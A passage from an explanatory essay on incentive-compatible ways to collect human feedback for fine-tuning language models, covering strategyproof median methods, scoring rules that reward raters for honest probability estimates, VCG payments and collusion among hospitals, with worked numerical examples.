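Making such lies useless can also lead to answers that raters value much less in total. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with *k* raters, any strategyproof method without payments achieves at most 1/*k* of the best possible welfare in the worst case. Suppose each of 100 raters has a different favourite answer, worth 1 to her, and all share a second choice worth almost 1 to each. The other answers are worth nothing to her. The shared second choice is worth nearly 100 in total. But when there are at least three options, a strategyproof method must follow a rater chosen without regard to what people report, pick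 from two options fixed in advance, or choose at random between such rules. Following one rater here produces a total of about 1.

To do better, Kleine Buening and colleagues assume the developer can adjust every quality of the chatbot's answers independently. Their method estimates how much weight each rater puts on each quality, takes the median weight, and chooses the chatbot's behavior cautiously to allow for errors in the estimates. Taking the median limits what a rater can gain by exaggerating, as it does under majority judgment. The possible gain from lying falls as each rater makes more comparisons, provided those comparisons cover the range of things the chatbot might do. The paper does not test the method in experiments.

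Kleine Buening and colleagues also claim that the method approaches the best possible welfare as raters and comparisons increase. Their proof requires the median weight to approach the average, which happens when opinions are symmetric but not when they are lopsided. In the town that voted on ramps, the average resident gained 32 dollars from them, but the median resident lost 20. Adding more residents in the same proportions would not close this gap, because the method resists exaggeration by ignoring the strong feelings of a minority.

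Copying a random rater for each question has the same weakness. It is strategyproof when each question offers only two answers, but Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that it can lose almost all the possible welfare if a small group cares a great deal and a large majority barely cares. They found no case this extreme, and only limited losses, in four sets of real preferences, including those of 2,387 people who compared answers from language models.

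### More weight for accurate raters

A developer could instead give honest raters more influence. In *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Hao and Duan (2024) have raters state the probability that one answer is better than another. The system takes a weighted average of these probabilities. After the better answer is revealed, the system reduces each rater's weight in proportion to her squared error.

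Suppose a rater thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that answer A is better. If she reports 60 per cent, her squared error will be 0.16 when A is better and 0.36 when it isn't, so her expected error is 0.24. If she claims to be certain, her expected error rises to 0.4. Reporting her honest estimate always gives the lowest expected error.

Other ways of scoring raters can reward exaggeration. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026) describes a rule that gives a rater a weight of 1 if her estimate is within 0.2 of the outcome, 0.5 if it is within 0.5, and 0 otherwise. Under this rule, the same rater can expect a weight of 0.3 if she says 60 per cent and 0.6 if she says 80. A common method that judges raters by their agreement with one another has a different flaw, because a rater can look reliable by siding with the majority.

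Hao and Duan prove that over *T* rounds with *N* raters, their system's total squared error exceeds that of the best single rater by at most 3√(*T* ln *N* / 2). With 100 raters, this limit averages 0.46 per round after 100 rounds and 0.046 after 10,000, which would take almost 200 years at one round a week. The limit is a worst case, and the system may do much better. In the 2024 simulations, which used randomly generated preferences and outcomes, its average error approached that of the best rater, while the excess error from simple averages and medians did not shrink. In the 2026 experiments, the most accurate rater's share of the weight rose to over 90 per cent.

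All this requires a correct answer that somebody can check. Road sensors can confirm a traffic jam, but nothing comparable can show whether a chatbot should describe strangers. Hao and Duan acknowledge that such checks are unavailable for ordinary online rating work. They also assume that raters want as much weight as possible for its own sake. Someone who wanted a particular outcome could earn weight by answering factual questions honestly, then use it on the subject she cared about. Even when the system works, it gives people more say based on how much they know rather than how much they care.

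### Who would pay, and for what?

VCG payments would charge raters for their influence. A contractor whom a developer paid a few dollars to compare answers would be unlikely to agree to give some of it back because her choices changed the model. Kleine Buening and colleagues think payments are often impractical, and Hao and Duan mention complicated billing. Charging anonymous users is even harder, and *Users as Annotators* (2025) points out that a developer can't give them contracts or test questions either.

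Many paid raters also have little reason to exaggerate to gain influence, since they may never use the finished model. They have more reason to work fast or to get more work. Hao and Duan cite evidence that many workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, lied about their background or the devices they owned to qualify for better-paid jobs. They also cite weather forecasters who overstated the chance of rain. These cases show that people misreport when it benefits them, but they don't show raters misreporting to steer a language model. None of the papers proposing these remedies documents such a case at an AI company, or names a developer that uses VCG payments to collect feedback. Raters' carelessness and lack of opinions, which Ghafouri and colleagues describe, may currently be the larger problem, and charging for influence would do little about either.

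The payments suit Sun and colleagues' hospitals better, because hospitals have budgets, a stake in the model and identities that the company can check. But a few hospitals in one city could easily talk to each other. Suppose two want a caution of 6 and a third wants 2, with the same losses and starting model as before. If all are honest, the company chooses 4.5, and each cautious hospital loses 2.25 dollars and pays 0.75, for a total of 3 dollars. If the cautious two agree to report 7, the company chooses 5 and their totals fall to 2.33 dollars each, while the third hospital's loss rises from 6.25 dollars to 9.
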